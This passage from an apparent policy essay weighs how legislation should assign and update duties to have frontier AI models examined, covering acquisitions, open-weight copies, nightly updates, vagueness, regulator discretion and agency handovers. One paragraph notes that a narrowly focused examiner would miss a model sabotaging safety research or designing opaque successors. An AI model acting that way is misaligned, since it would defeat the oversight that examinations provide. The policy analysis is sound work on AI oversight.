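Bankruptcy shows the advantage of assigning the duty to have a model examined to whoever controls it. A buyer such as the one that won Character.AI's platform would need an examination of any highly capable model it acquired, whoever trained it. But if the model has not changed since its last examination, the clause should let the buyer rely on that result, because repeating the work would cost money and reveal nothing new.

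The same amendment would fix the clause's worst mistake. Someone who downloads an open-weight model takes control of a copy, so on a literal reading a student with a copy on a university computer would need a federal examination. The drafter meant to cover people who change a model in dangerous ways. A better version would let anyone who runs an examined model unchanged rely on the existing result. It would still apply to thousands of people who make small modifications, and no agency could find them all. The first clause avoids this problem because it doesn't cover them.

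For a model that changes continuously, the functional clause depends on the developer's judgment of which changes are likely to alter the result. A company that updates its model every night makes 365 versions a year, but if an examination takes three weeks, one team can examine only about 17 of them. A developer that wants to avoid examinations can also describe each change as minor. The clause could require an examination every three months as well as after any major change, so that small changes could not accumulate unexamined for long.

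Neither clause fully covers automated research. The functional clause applies before a model does sustained work inside the company, months before the first clause would, and the Secretary can add criteria if efficient training methods make the compute figure too high. But an examiner who looks only for help with biological weapons would not notice that the model was sabotaging safety research or designing successors that nobody understood, so checking for these problems should be a separate function. ARI treats automated research as its own area of risk and would have developers report on it every quarter, and again within four business days of any material change.

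The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the first clause, because all six changes alter an institution. In a decade when companies, agencies and training methods stayed much the same, that clause would work with less argument and lower legal bills. The case for the functional clause depends on expecting change, which is reasonable given the past two years of AI policy. But a drafter writing a rule for a single year could sensibly choose the first clause.

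### Can anyone tell what the law requires?

People should be able to find out what a law requires before they can be punished for breaking it. American courts can strike down a law that is too vague for an ordinary person to understand or that invites arbitrary enforcement. A developer can tell, at least roughly, whether training a model took 10^26 operations, but may honestly disagree with a regulator about which changes are "likely to alter the result".

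The law could give weight to the published list of acceptable tests proposed earlier, as electronic commerce law does to designated signature services. The examiner could also list changes that do not require a new examination. The law would presume that a developer who followed the list had complied, unless the developer knew of a danger that the listed tests missed. A developer that used another method could still show that it worked. Each entry should expire after about a year to keep the list current.

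An agency's list of tests brings back some of the detail that functional wording removed, but the agency can replace the list in weeks, while a legislature may take years to amend a statute. A developer might still learn of a danger that no listed test covers and have to decide for itself what to do. The law should probably require judgment in that case, but it could limit fines to developers that hid the danger or made no serious attempt to examine it.

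### How much the regulator may decide

An official with the power to update the criteria could extend the law to companies the legislature never meant to cover, or make it ineffective. ARI mainly guards against this by fixing the broad categories in the statute, as in its plan for disclosures on automated research. The functional clause above uses another protection, letting the Secretary add criteria but not remove them.

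A drawback of one-way powers is that if the Secretary adds a bad criterion, it stays until the choice of criteria expires or Congress finds time to remove it. A numerical limit would allow changes in both directions. The statute could let the Secretary raise or lower the compute figure by up to a factor of four each year, with published reasons. That would be enough to follow the recent growth in frontier training runs, but not enough to exempt the whole industry at once. An official could still raise the figure 64-fold in three years, so the legislature would have to monitor the changes.

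Courts also limit regulators' discretion. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that judges should not defer to an agency's reading of a statute merely because the statute is ambiguous. A vague functional clause may therefore leave the final decision to a judge instead of an expert regulator. If lawmakers want the regulator to decide which tests are acceptable, they should say so explicitly in the statute.

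### Whom to blame when nobody does the job

When a duty can pass from one body to another, each has an excuse for not doing it. The first can claim that it was about to resume testing, and the second that its turn had not come. An idle agency could also complete one token examination every six months to keep its role and its budget.

The law can reduce both problems by making one official responsible at any given time and publishing the date of each handover. It could also require the examiner to report how many models were due for examination and how many it examined. An agency that examined one model out of forty would then be hard to defend, and the law could make the handover depend on the share of due models examined, instead of requiring that the agency has stopped work entirely.

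Naming a successor may also make neglect easier. Legislators who know that the Department of Energy will step in might cut the first agency's budget without admitting that they are ending its work. The successor also needs staff before the handover, because it cannot hire a team of biologists quickly. Paying two agencies to be ready costs more, and some of that money will look wasted in years when the first one does its job. Having the successor conduct a small share of the examinations from the start would keep its staff in practice.

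### If the list of functions is wrong

Functional wording can make a mistake last longer, because a rule that describes the wrong function may seem sensible for decades, whereas people eventually notice when a rule names an obsolete agency. The requirement that an electronic shipping document be unique is a mild example. It seemed to describe what paper did, and more than twenty years passed before a replacement text appeared.

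The nine-year expiry in ARI's plan would force lawmakers to review the list, but if they deadlocked, the good functions would lapse along with the bad ones. Under the functional clause above, the choice of examiner and criteria expires after five years, while the duty to have dangerous models examined continues until Congress repeals it. This follows from the premise that functions outlast institutions, but it risks keeping a duty that turns out to be useless.

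It also leaves a gap if Congress lets the examiner lapse without appointing another, because developers would then have a duty that nobody could help them fulfil. The clause should therefore keep the old examiner and criteria in place for another year, then let developers use any qualified independent examiner.

Reviewers can check the list for mistakes by applying the three tests used to draw it up, starting with whether a harm would go unchecked without the function. They should also ask whether any function on the list would have caught the harms that occurred. If several serious incidents fall outside every function, the list is missing one. If examiners have spent five years on a function without finding anything or changing anyone's behaviour, the danger may be smaller than lawmakers thought, or the examiners may be looking in the wrong place. Reviewers would have to find out which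 before recommending that Congress drop the function.
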